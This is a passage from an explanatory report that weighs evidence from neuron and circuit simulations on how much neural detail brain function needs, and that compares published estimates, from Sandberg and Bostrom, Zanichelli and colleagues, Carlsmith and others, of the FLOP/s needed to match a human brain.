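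The sphinx walked at least as convincingly with 302 neurons, 422 times fewer. By the same reasoning, the human brain would need only 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That figure is meaningless because the worm's neurons were not doing the job of a fly's brain. Forecasters likewise cannot use Eon's walking to infer how much detail is required, since the trained controllers would produce walking with almost any source of commands. The error makes human-level AI look closer, the opposite effect of IBM's 2009 method, because it attributes skills that came from elsewhere to a brain model that needs little compute.

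The sphinx sets an upper limit on the computing a simulated fly needs to walk, as a robot cat that hunted would have done for hunting in IBM's program. The limit has to include the computing used by both the worm network and the trained decoder, and it doesn't show how much a fly needs to learn, court or escape.

Shiu's 2024 experiments are much better evidence about neural detail than the video, because they compared the model's predictions with living flies and had no trained layer to correct the model's mistakes. They support using point neurons to trace which cells drive which in two fairly simple circuits. To find out whether point neurons are enough for harder tasks, researchers have to change only the neuron model, as some have done with single cells and small networks.

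## Experiments on how much neural detail function needs

Researchers can directly test what a point neuron leaves out by feeding thousands of input spikes to a detailed model of one cell and looking for the simplest program that gives the same output. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) did this in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, using deep neural networks, the layered programs behind most current AI. Other researchers have changed the level of detail in whole circuits or measured how signals travel through a worm's small nervous system.

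### Seven layers for one cell

Beniaguev and colleagues used a computer model of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory type in the cortex. Other scientists had built the model from measurements of rat neurons, with a realistic tree of dendrites that can produce local spikes. The team sent it random input spikes and recorded its voltage and output every millisecond. They then trained networks to predict both from the recent input alone.

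As a check, they first trained a network to imitate a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A single hidden unit (one artificial neuron between input and output) was enough, and they could read the neuron's time constant from the learned weights.

The pyramidal cell was much harder to imitate. Ordinary networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, fit it poorly. The team got a good fit only with a temporal convolutional network, which scans its input with filters that each cover a short stretch of time. This network had seven layers of 128 units and explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. For predicting spikes, it scored 0.991 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score is less impressive than it sounds because almost every millisecond contains no spike, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce frequent false spikes.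 In the test with the simpler neuron, the team chose a setting with false alarms in 0.2% of the empty milliseconds, or about two false spikes per second.

Most of the difficulty in imitating the cell came from its NMDA receptors. The model's excitatory synapses have both AMPA receptors, which let current in whenever a signal arrives, and NMDA receptors, which let much current in only if the surrounding voltage is already raised. The effect of an NMDA receptor therefore depends on whether neighbouring synapses have just been active, and its current lasts for tens of milliseconds. Carlsmith reports that when the team removed the NMDA currents, an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the cell.

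The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that a network needs five to eight layers to match a cortical neuron with NMDA receptors. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the team's research centre in Jerusalem, gives the requirement as about 600 to 900 artificial point neurons. Five layers of 128 units make 640 and seven make 896, so this figure is probably just a count of the units in the network.

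### The same cell at a thousandth of the cost

Carlsmith worked out what the seven-layer network costs to run. The cell has 1,278 inputs, and each filter covers 35 milliseconds. With his method and 86 billion neurons, the calculation for each millisecond is:

first layer = 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.73 million multiplications

other six layers = 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.44 million multiplications

Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the count doubles:

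one neuron = 9.17 million × 2 × 1,000 = 1.83 × 10^10 FLOP/s

human brain = 1.83 × 10^10 × 86 billion = 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s

Most of this computing goes to reading the input, which the one-layer network that imitates the cell without NMDA receptors still has to do. If its input also covers the previous 35 milliseconds, it needs 62% as much computing as the seven-layer network.

Carlsmith estimates that an average synapse in the brain receives at most about one spike per second. At that rate, the 44,730 input values in a 35-millisecond window would contain about 45 spikes, and the rest would be zeros. A program that skipped the zeros would cut the first layer's work by a factor of about a thousand. The one-layer network would then need very little computation, while the deeper one would still have six layers to compute. The NMDA receptors make a big difference to the computation needed, a factor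 of about 1,200, only if the zeros are skipped.

Beniaguev and colleagues described their network as an upper bound and released their data so that others could look for a smaller one. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues found one, the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron. It matches the same cell, including its NMDA receptors, with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, compared with millions for the convolutional network. A convolutional network has no memory, so it must reprocess recent input at every step. The newer model keeps internal values that fade at different speeds, much as a real neuron's voltages and currents do, and only has to update them. If it uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, it needs at most 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s.

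| Program that stands in for each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 1.8 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Seven-layer network, skipping zeros in the input | 6.9 × 10^9 | 5.9 × 10^20 |
| One-layer network, cell without NMDA receptors | 1.1 × 10^10 | about 10^21 |
| One-layer network, same cell, skipping zeros | 5.8 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 2 × 10^7 | 1.7 × 10^18 |

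The total falls by a factor of about 900 from the seven-layer network to the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, although the biology is the same. A brain estimate based on the 2020 network would therefore have included the inefficiency of one type of program. Carlsmith gave the result little weight at the time, partly because he thought, correctly, that a smaller network might exist.

The seven-layer network may not need fewer operations than the detailed model it replaces. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku used about 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per neuron per second of brain time, close to the network's 1.8 × 10^10. The comparison is rough, since the Fugaku neurons probably can't produce local spikes in their dendrites. Beniaguev and colleagues say that their network saves a great deal of computing, but their evidence is that it runs faster. Modern processors are much better at dense multiplication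 than at solving the equations of a branching cell, so the network could run much faster without doing less arithmetic.

### Firing rates or single spikes

How complex a neuron looks also depends on how closely a network has to match it. Carlsmith lists a 2003 study in which Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues imitated another detailed model of a pyramidal cell with a network of only two layers. The network explained 94% of the variation in the cell's output, compared with 82% for a single layer. Beniaguev's team later got a similar score with seven layers, but they predicted their cell's voltage at every millisecond, while Poirazi's team predicted only an average firing rate.

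Neuroscientists still disagree about which of these matters. Some neurons clearly use precise timing, such as those that owls use to locate sounds. But neurons often respond differently to repeats of the same stimulus, and the brain copes with noise that shifts the timing of its spikes. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not all. If he is right, much of what the seven-layer network learned to reproduce may not affect the animal's behavior.

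Dario Amodei, who was then advising Open Philanthropy and now runs Anthropic, suggested to Carlsmith a more general reason to expect dendrites to be cheap. A dendrite is a tree, so each synapse feeds into one branch and each branch feeds into the next. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition costs 1 FLOP, and a nonlinear step (one whose output is not simply proportional to its input, like a threshold) costs 10. Giving the neuron ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, changes the cost like this:

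point neuron = 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

neuron with ten branches = 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The branches add only 11% to the computation. Even with as many nonlinear steps as inputs, the computation would rise by a factor of about 11 at most. A deep network needs far more because each unit can take input from every unit in the previous layer, which branches of a tree cannot do.

Carlsmith points out that the argument is weaker than it looks because it counts an operation for every input at every step. An efficient program would add an input only when a spike arrives. With 1,000 inputs each firing once a second, that is about one addition per millisecond, so a point neuron needs 11 FLOP per step. A neuron with 100 branches that all need a nonlinear operation every millisecond needs about 1,100 FLOP per step, a hundred times as many, so the limit that the tree structure sets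 on compute is not always low.

Even if imitating a neuron takes a lot of compute, the neuron may not do anything useful with its complexity. Carlsmith notes that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing for useful computation by teaching a single pyramidal neuron a task their deep network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron succeeded, the case for computing in dendrites would be very strong. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that it would succeed.

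In recordings from living animals, one study that Carlsmith cites found dendrites spiking five to ten times as often as the cell body. Since spikes use a lot of energy, the dendritic spikes probably serve some purpose, which may include learning. In 2025 William Wright and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, followed individual synapses in mice that were learning a movement. Synapses on the upper dendrites tended to strengthen when they were active together with their neighbours, while those on the lower dendrites strengthened when they were active together with the cell's own spikes. A standard point neuron can't follow the first rule, because its synapses have no neighbours. Researchers had to observe real dendrites to discover that there were two rules, but a modeller could apply both by storing a branch number for each synapse, which would take far less computation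 than simulating the branches.

### A mouse visual cortex built twice

Results from single cells don't settle whether the cells' details still matter in a network. In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute built models of the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, at two levels of detail. Sejnowski had suggested a similar comparison to Modha and Markram in 2009. Each model had about 230,000 neurons, and in 2026 the Allen Institute still used a model of that size as its example of what modellers have achieved in the mouse.

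In one version, every neuron was a more flexible form of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In the other, the roughly 52,000 neurons at the centre were detailed models with compartments, and simpler neurons surrounded them to supply realistic input. The two versions had identical wiring. The team ran both with the same visual stimuli and compared the activity with recordings from mice.

The two versions performed similarly, and their neurons had much the same spread of firing rates. None of the team's questions required the detailed neurons. Point neurons are the sensible choice for studying firing rates in this piece of cortex, since they give about the same answer with far less computing.

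The experiment had a serious weakness as a test of whether dendrites matter, though. The detailed neurons had realistic shapes, but they had ion channels only at the cell body. Their dendrites carried current passively and could not produce the local spikes that made Beniaguev's cell so hard to imitate. The team also adjusted the synaptic strengths in each version to get realistic firing rates, which made agreement on firing rates more likely. Neither version had a task, so nobody could check whether one of them performed better at vision.

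### Detailed neurons in a model with tasks

Spaun, a 2012 model from Chris Eliasmith's group, recognises digits, remembers lists and counts, using neurons much simpler than Blue Brain's. In 2016 Eliasmith, Jan Gosmann and Xuan Choo replaced some of its point neurons with detailed ones that had compartments and ion channels to make BioSpaun, which did about as well as Spaun on all three tasks.

Spaun had already performed these tasks with point neurons, so point neurons are enough for them. BioSpaun showed that using detailed neurons doesn't prevent the model from performing them. This was not guaranteed, because detailed neurons respond to input in more complicated ways. But the group's method makes success likely. The designers decide what each group of neurons should compute, then calculate the connection strengths that make the group compute it. This calculation compensates as well as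 it can for how the individual neurons behave. An evolved brain might instead use dendrites for something that a designer working with functions of whole groups would never think of.

The extra detail did make one new experiment possible. The team simulated tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, which blocks the sodium channels that neurons need to fire, and observed how the model's performance changed. The original Spaun has no sodium channels, so they could not have done this properly with it. This supports Markram's medical argument for detailed models.

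Spaun's tasks are also very small compared with what people do, so they can't rule out that a harder ability, such as learning quickly from a few examples, depends on processes inside the neuron.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Four decades after biologists mapped the connections of *C. elegans*, modellers still can't reproduce most of what the worm does. Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate the animal, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its nervous system's biological behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues have since reported (2025) that worm models with simulated bodies reproduce specific behaviours, but a reviewer of *The digital sphinx* still described such efforts in 2026 as "largely unsatisfying".

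The reviewer pointed out that the map doesn't even show which connections excite and which inhibit. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton measured how signals travel between neurons in the worm's head. They used light to activate the neurons one at a time and watched the others for changes in calcium, a sign of activity. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons and recorded whether each signal excited or inhibited the receiving neuron, how strong it was and how long it took.

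The results differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring. Neurons often responded even though no synapse connected them to the activated neuron. Some of these responses disappeared in mutant worms that cannot properly release neuropeptides, which can drift between cells without a synapse. The measured map also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

Randi's team found neuropeptide signals that took effect in less than a second, and suggested that some do the same job as ordinary transmitters. A model that leaves out neuropeptides may therefore get even quick responses wrong. This partly undercuts Carlsmith's reasons for giving neuropeptides little weight in his 2020 estimate, which were that they spread slowly, act on groups of cells and are released rarely. In one type of hormone-releasing neuron, it takes several hundred spikes to release a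 single packet.

The effect on computing power is still probably small, because a signal that builds up over a few hundred milliseconds needs perhaps ten updates a second, while a model neuron's voltage needs a thousand or more. The worm modellers lack knowledge of which cells release which molecules, which cells respond, and how strongly. With only 302 neurons to simulate, they could use a lot of computing power to model each one. Their failure strongly suggests that a wiring diagram is not enough to build a working copy of an animal, but it is only weak evidence about how many FLOP/s a brain needs.

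The same shortage of information affects larger connectomes. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied it in 2025 with pairs of artificial networks that had the same wiring and connection strengths but different neuron properties. They adjusted one network to reproduce the activity of the other. The shared wiring often did little to determine the activity, so many different settings were possible. When they also used recordings from a small share of the neurons, the adjusted network usually matched the activity of the rest too. This suggests that for the worm and the fly, a moderate number of good recordings could help more than a more detailed neuron model.

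Modellers who know a circuit's task can sometimes use it in place of recordings. The worm modellers did not know what their circuit was for, but Janne Lappalainen and colleagues did when they modelled part of the fly's visual system. In 2024 they built a network of simple neurons without spikes, using the wiring of 64 cell types, and trained the unknown settings until the network could detect motion. Its neurons then behaved like the real ones in 26 earlier studies.

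Biologists have known for decades what another small circuit does. Its roughly 30 neurons, in the stomach of crabs and lobsters, produce the rhythms that move the stomach's muscles. Neuron models with a single compartment and Hodgkin–Huxley equations reproduce those rhythms well. One group simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of the circuit, and found that very different synaptic strengths and ion channels could give almost the same rhythm. So a modeller doesn't need the exact values from any real animal, at least to produce that rhythm. But Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who has spent much of her career on this circuit, told Carlsmith that most models fail to change smoothly from one rhythm to another as the animal does.

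### Simple or complex until shown otherwise

None of these experiments comes close to settling how much neural detail function needs, so experts start from the opposite defaults that Carlsmith noticed. Until someone shows otherwise, some assume a neuron is simple and others assume it is complex.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, told Carlsmith that a simple model, the integrate-and-fire neuron or something like it, is adequate. He also doubts that science is missing major parts of the brain, given how much nervous systems have been studied. Christiano argued from computer science that it is hard to think of any useful function for which a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron would be a better building block than something simpler. AI gives this some support, since its artificial neurons are even simpler than point neurons and developers can swap one nonlinear step for another with little effect.

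Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed neuron models, said by contrast that many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis and are more a matter of habit. Eric Jonas, who works on machine learning and neuroscience, thought active dendrites could conceivably multiply the computing needed by 10 to 100,000. Larson warned against counting successes, because the parts of the brain that researchers haven't yet explained may be the ones where simple models don't work. Carlsmith answers that the successes come mostly from sensory and motor systems, where scientists can observe the inputs and outputs. That seems to explain some of the pattern well, but it doesn't show that the rest of the brain is just as simple.

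Both sides appeal to evolution. Some of Carlsmith's experts argued that the first neurons must have done something very basic, and that evolution then rearranged them without making each one much more capable. De Schutter replied that evolution works by adding complexity, not by simplifying. Neither argument yields a numerical estimate, and each could be true of different parts of the same cell. Several experts admitted that opinions in the field, sometimes including their own, depend a good deal on gut feeling, training, and the wish for one's own research to matter.

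The burden of proof should depend on the model's purpose. Anyone who claims to have copied a particular animar should have to show that the missing details don't matter, because a copy can go wrong in any of them. A forecaster doesn't need a copy, so unexplained molecules are a reason to widen the range of estimates, but not to move the central estimate to the top of it. Carlsmith makes much the same point about learning, where ignorance is greatest, arguing that a very high figure isn't the best guess just because it can't be ruled out. He thought that even a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron was more than the brain's tasks require. The smaller imitation model from 2023 gives that view some support, but it still needs roughly 17 times as much computing as a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model.

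### Testing neuroscience on a microprocessor

All of this assumes that neuroscientists would recognise the important details. Jonas and Konrad Kording tested that assumption in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely and that powered early home computers and game consoles. They simulated its 3,510 transistors and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

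The researchers had the chip's full wiring diagram and the state of every transistor at every moment, which is more complete data than any neuroscientist has had about a brain. Using standard methods from neuroscience, they disabled transistors one at a time to see which games stopped working, and found some that seemed to matter for only one game. Each transistor does a small general job, such as part of an addition, which one game happens to use in a way that the others don't, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. The researchers also looked for transistors that responded to the brightness of the screen, and for patterns in the activity of the whole chip. They found plenty of structure, but almost nothing that would have led them to how the chip works, with its registers, its adders and its cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

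Comparing a chip to a brain is unfair in some ways. Engineers designed the 6502 to be compact, so losing one transistor often stops it completely, while brains usually survive the loss of a few neurons. Neuroscientists also have better tests than disabling one part at a time. But the study still weakens an argument that both sides use. If these methods can miss an adder in a chip with 3,510 parts, then failing to find an important computation in a dendrite is poor evidence that none exists. Finding that a molecule affects behaviour is equally poor evidence that a program has to include it.

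The same chip also illustrates how inaccurate an estimate based on counting low-level parts can be. The original 6502 ran at about a million steps per second. Carlsmith describes a simulation of its transistors that managed about a thousand steps per second on a computer running at about a billion, so simulating each step of the old chip took a million steps on the newer computer. He made a similar estimate for the V100, a graphics chip that AI developers used widely at the time. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. An outsider who counted one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times the chip's actual capacity.

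A compute estimate based on counting neurons and synapses could be too high for the same reason. Carlsmith adds that it could also be too low if the chosen parts are too crude to reproduce what the brain does. An estimate based on the 6502's transistors is certainly too high, because emulators that carry out whole instructions without simulating transistors play the same games at full speed. The brain estimate can't be checked this way, because nobody has a model at any level of detail that does what a human brain does.

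## Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain

No program yet does everything a human brain does, so researchers can only estimate how many FLOP/s one would need. They usually choose a level of detail, count the brain's parts at that level and multiply by the FLOP/s needed for each part. Estimates range from about 10^13 to more than 10^30 FLOP/s. Most of that spread comes from the level of detail chosen, and some comes from different ideas of what it means to match a brain.

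### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, give the widest set of estimates. Their roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007. It sorts possible brain models into 11 levels of detail, and for eight of them it estimates how many parts a program would have to update and how often. They assume that one update takes 1 FLOP at level 3, 10 at level 4 and 1,000 at the more detailed levels.

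| Level | What the model tracks | Parts to update | Updates per second | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Spikes and the state of each synapse | 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in compartments | 10^15 compartments | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Also transmitters and other small molecules | 10^18 concentrations | 10,000 | 10^25 |
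| 7 | Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10^19 concentrations | 10,000 | 10^26 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10,000 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Also where the complexes are inside the cell | 10^21 states | 1 million | 10^30 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 |

In an informal poll, workshop participants favoured levels 4 to 6, which require 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s respectively. Two participants hoped that a less detailed model would be enough, and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The roadmap's acknowledgements name only 13 participants, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation probably take the idea more seriously than most neuroscientists do. Even so, the computing power required at their favoured levels varies by a factor of ten million. Quoting the roadmap's full range as 10^15 to 10^30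 FLOP/s leaves out level 10.

A level of detail is sufficient only if a model can summarise everything below it without getting the larger picture wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, because an emulator can work with ones and zeros and ignore the electric currents in the original chip. Predicting a turbulent fluid in detail, however, requires simulating even the smallest eddies. Nobody knows whether the brain has scale separation, or at which level. The first emulation may also need more detail than later ones, since its builders won't yet know what they can leave out.

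The sums behind the table are rough, and Sandberg and Bostrom themselves call them "quite debatable." At level 4, their own inputs multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. At level 5, they assume 10,000 compartments per neuron, although two to five may be enough for many purposes. With five, the same method gives:

level 5 = 100 billion neurons × 5 compartments × 1,000 FLOP × 10,000 updates = 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s

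This is 2,000 times lower than the figure in the table. The model still belongs at level 5, but it leaves out the synapses.

Their appendix also estimates that simulating neurons with 10,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments each would take only 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The calculation allows 1,200 FLOP per compartment per second, but one compartment needs roughly that much per millisecond. Correcting this apparent error raises the estimate to 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. None of these problems changes the overall picture, because the levels are so far apart. But 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 are still cited as reference figures, for example in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, and they look more exact than they are.

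### Two scenarios from 2025

In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues still called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain." They worked out two examples rather than trying to cover every level.

The "simplified lower-bound" scenario uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose response rises and fades after each spike. The "moderately complex" scenario gives each neuron five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, and its synapses also briefly weaken or strengthen when they fire repeatedly. These are roughly levels 4 and 5 on the roadmap's scale.

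For a human-scale simulation, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the report's website, give about 10 exaFLOP/s (10^19 FLOP/s) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. A mouse brain would need 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. The website doesn't divide these figures between the two scenarios, but the cost of the neurons alone is easy to work out from the report:

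simple neurons = 86 billion × 40 FLOP × 1,000 milliseconds = 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

five-compartment neurons = 86 billion × 5 × 1,000 FLOP × 1,000 milliseconds = 4.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

Both are far below 10^19 FLOP/s, so the synapses probably account for most of the total. With 100 trillion synapses, 10^19 FLOP/s works out to 100,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 10 FLOP per time step of 0.1 milliseconds. That seems reasonable for a program that updates every synapse at every step.

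The largest computers can already supply this much arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Colossus, a 100,000-chip cluster built by the AI company xAI, could in theory exceed 100 exaFLOP/s, ten times the requirement. They count 16-bit operations, which are less precise than those used in the standard supercomputer ranking and much faster on AI chips. They also assume that the connections between chips don't slow the program down, which they admit may not be true in practice.

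Schons gives a lower estimate in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. He puts a neuron and its synapses at 1 to 10 million operations per second, or 8.6 × 10^16 to 8.6 × 10^17 for a human brain. This is 12 to 116 times lower than the figure on the website, and he doesn't explain the difference, although he led the team that produced both. Part of it may come from how often the program updates each synapse, since Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that updating synapses only when spikes arrive could cut the total by a few orders of magnitude. The saving is smaller in networks that spike often, and for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, because their voltages and channels change continuously.

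Neither scenario includes glia or the chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons. Neither allows lasting changes in the synapses, so the simulated brain could not form new memories. For a forecaster this is the most serious omission, because a person who could not remember anything new could not do most jobs. The estimates also leave out the computing needed to fit the model to data before it can run, which Zanichelli and colleagues thought too variable to estimate.

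### Counting spikes

Carlsmith's 2020 report asks how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, not how much it would take to copy one. He gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter companion piece, reduces it to one formula:

total FLOP/s = ordinary signalling between neurons + learning + all other signalling

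He concentrates on signals between cells because a process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out or summarise everything else that happens inside the neuron.

For ordinary signalling, the program has to calculate the effect of each spike at each synapse it reaches. Carlsmith assumes that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that neurons spike an average of 0.1 to 1 times per second. Simple models need about 1 FLOP to add a spike's effect to the receiving neuron. He allows up to 100 FLOPs in case the real process is more complicated.

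low estimate = 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

high estimate = 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

The program also has to work out when each neuron fires. He allows 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron for this, and the top of that range covers a Hodgkin–Huxley model with a single compartment. For 10^11 neurons, the cost is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A middling case would be:

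spikes at synapses = 10^14 × 1 × 10 = 10^15 FLOP/s

firing decisions = 10^11 neurons × 10,000 = 10^15 FLOP/s

total = 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s

Better measurements could settle the number of synapses and the firing rate regardless of the model. The other two inputs, the FLOP per spike and the FLOP/s per neuron, depend on the model's level of detail. Using five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron would raise the compute for firing decisions to about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, above the top of the range. If each neuron needed the seven-layer network that imitates a pyramidal cell, the total would be about 10^21 FLOP/s.

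Much of the difference between Carlsmith's estimate and the 2008 roadmap's comes from how often they update each synapse, not from biology. At level 4, the roadmap updates every synapse 1,000 times a second. Carlsmith counts an update only when a spike arrives, which happens 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. With the same number of synapses and the same number of operations per update, the roadmap's method therefore gives an estimate 1,000 to 10,000 times higher. The extra updates are needed only if a synapse changes noticeably between spikes.

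His firing rates are also lower than those in many earlier estimates. The roadmap lists Bostrom's 1998 estimate of 10^17 operations per second, for which he assumed 100 spikes per second. At one spike per second, the same calculation gives 10^15.

Learning is a larger source of doubt. Carlsmith thinks several existing models of learning would fit within 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Many of the processes involved are slow, so a program could update them less often than it handles spikes. He expects other signals, such as those from glia or drifting chemicals, to need little extra computing power, even where they strongly affect behaviour. As with neuropeptides, this is mainly because they are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. This seems right for most of these signals, but the argument is based on known mechanisms, and he admits that the category also has to cover unknown ones.

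The mechanistic estimate could also be too high. Groups of neurons often act together, so modelling every cell may be unnecessary. The brain also evolved under limits on space, energy and growth, and evolution could only modify existing designs. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower number more convincing than those for a higher one.

### Estimates from the eye, energy and wiring

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up the computing power for that job to the whole brain. Hans Moravec used the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that its job was to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations per second. Estimates based on more recent deep neural networks, which predict how the retina's output cells will fire, suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for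 the whole retina.

The brain is 1,000 to 1 million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith gets:

from Moravec's figure = 10^9 × (10^3 to 10^6) = 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second

from deep networks = (10^13 to 10^14) × (10^3 to 10^6) = 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s

The lowest and highest figures in these ranges differ by a factor of 100 million, even though they are for the same piece of tissue. Moravec's figure is probably too low, because the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changing light. The networks, on the other hand, may use far more computing power than the task requires. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience, so it may not be a representative sample.

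Another version of the method compares the visual cortex with programs that sort pictures into categories. EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture, so it would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match the ten pictures a second that a person can recognise. The visual cortex has roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. If it only sorted pictures, and did so no better than EfficientNet-B2, scaling up by the number of neurons would give 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

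But the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and people still recognised objects more reliably than these programs did in 2020. If sorting pictures at this standard were 1% of the visual cortex's work, the estimate would rise to between 10^13 and 10^14, though nobody knows the real percentage. Carlsmith treats the visual cortex as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low, and the high estimates from the retina as even weaker evidence.

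The limit method uses physics to look for a ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, a system that erases one bit of information must give off a minimum amount of heat, which depends on its temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts at about 310 kelvin, so:

minimum energy per bit = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3.0 × 10^−21 joules

most bits the brain can erase = 20 ÷ (3.0 × 10^−21) = 6.7 × 10^21 per second

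If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit that the brain erases, about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s would be enough. This assumption is the estimate's weak point. Landauer's principle limits only the erasing of information, so a process that erases nothing could in theory avoid the limit. Physics also doesn't guarantee that one FLOP can replace one erased bit. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method airtight, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this figure. Several of the experts he consulted, though not all, were quite confident about this.

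The brain almost certainly uses far more than the minimum energy per bit. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle accounted for this in 1989 by basing his estimate on the energy that real nerve signals use. Sandberg and Bostrom's list of earlier estimates gives his result as about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, with a range from 10^13 to 10^16. This is close to the mechanistic estimates, as expected, since both methods in effect count nerve signals.

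The communication method measures how much information moves around the brain, then asks how much computing usually goes with that much communication in a machine. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and says that he hasn't vetted its estimates. On the hardware trends that Zanichelli and colleagues report, computing per unit of communication between chips rises about 45-fold in ten years. The method would therefore give an estimate about 45 times higher for the same brain if it used today's machines instead of machines from a decade ago.

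### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. He assigns a probability below 10% to the possibility that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required.

These probabilities express his own confidence and were not calculated from a formula. He is a philosopher by training and says he is not an expert in neuroscience, computer science or physics. He consulted more than 30 experts, but did not try hard to make them a representative sample. Some joined because another expert recommended them, and all had to be willing to discuss the question. He warns that such selection effects plausibly favour people sympathetic to lower FLOP/s requirements. A neuroscientist who thinks the exercise hopeless may well have declined. This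 affects his conclusions directly because he relies on expert opinion for both his mechanistic range and the physical limit.

He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and that data reaches the processors fast enough to keep them busy. In 2020, a $10,000 graphics chip could reach about 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them would have supplied the 10^15 FLOP/s in his estimate. But he did not claim that ten such chips could do a brain's work, even with the right software, because they might not have enough memory or fast enough connections.

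Later writers have tended to repeat the number without its caveats. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10^15 FLOP/s from Carlsmith as the amount that would "replicate brain-like competence in a brain-like way." Carlsmith's main conclusion doesn't require the program to work like a brain, although in an appendix he gives a median of about 10^15 for one particular kind of brain model. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, as a deliberately rough unit for expressing the world's computing power. This is a fair use, but the range covers only the top half of the one Carlsmith found plausible, and nothing learned since 2020 justifies ruling out the bottom half.

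### Copying a brain and doing its work

An emulation has to reproduce the causal processes inside the brain, including whatever makes one person's memories and habits different from another's. At the 2007 workshop, the neuroscientist John Fiala said that this probably requires at least level 4, and level 6 or a more detailed level to capture everything that ion channels and other molecules contribute. A machine that only has to do a person's work can ignore all of this if it gets the right results another way.

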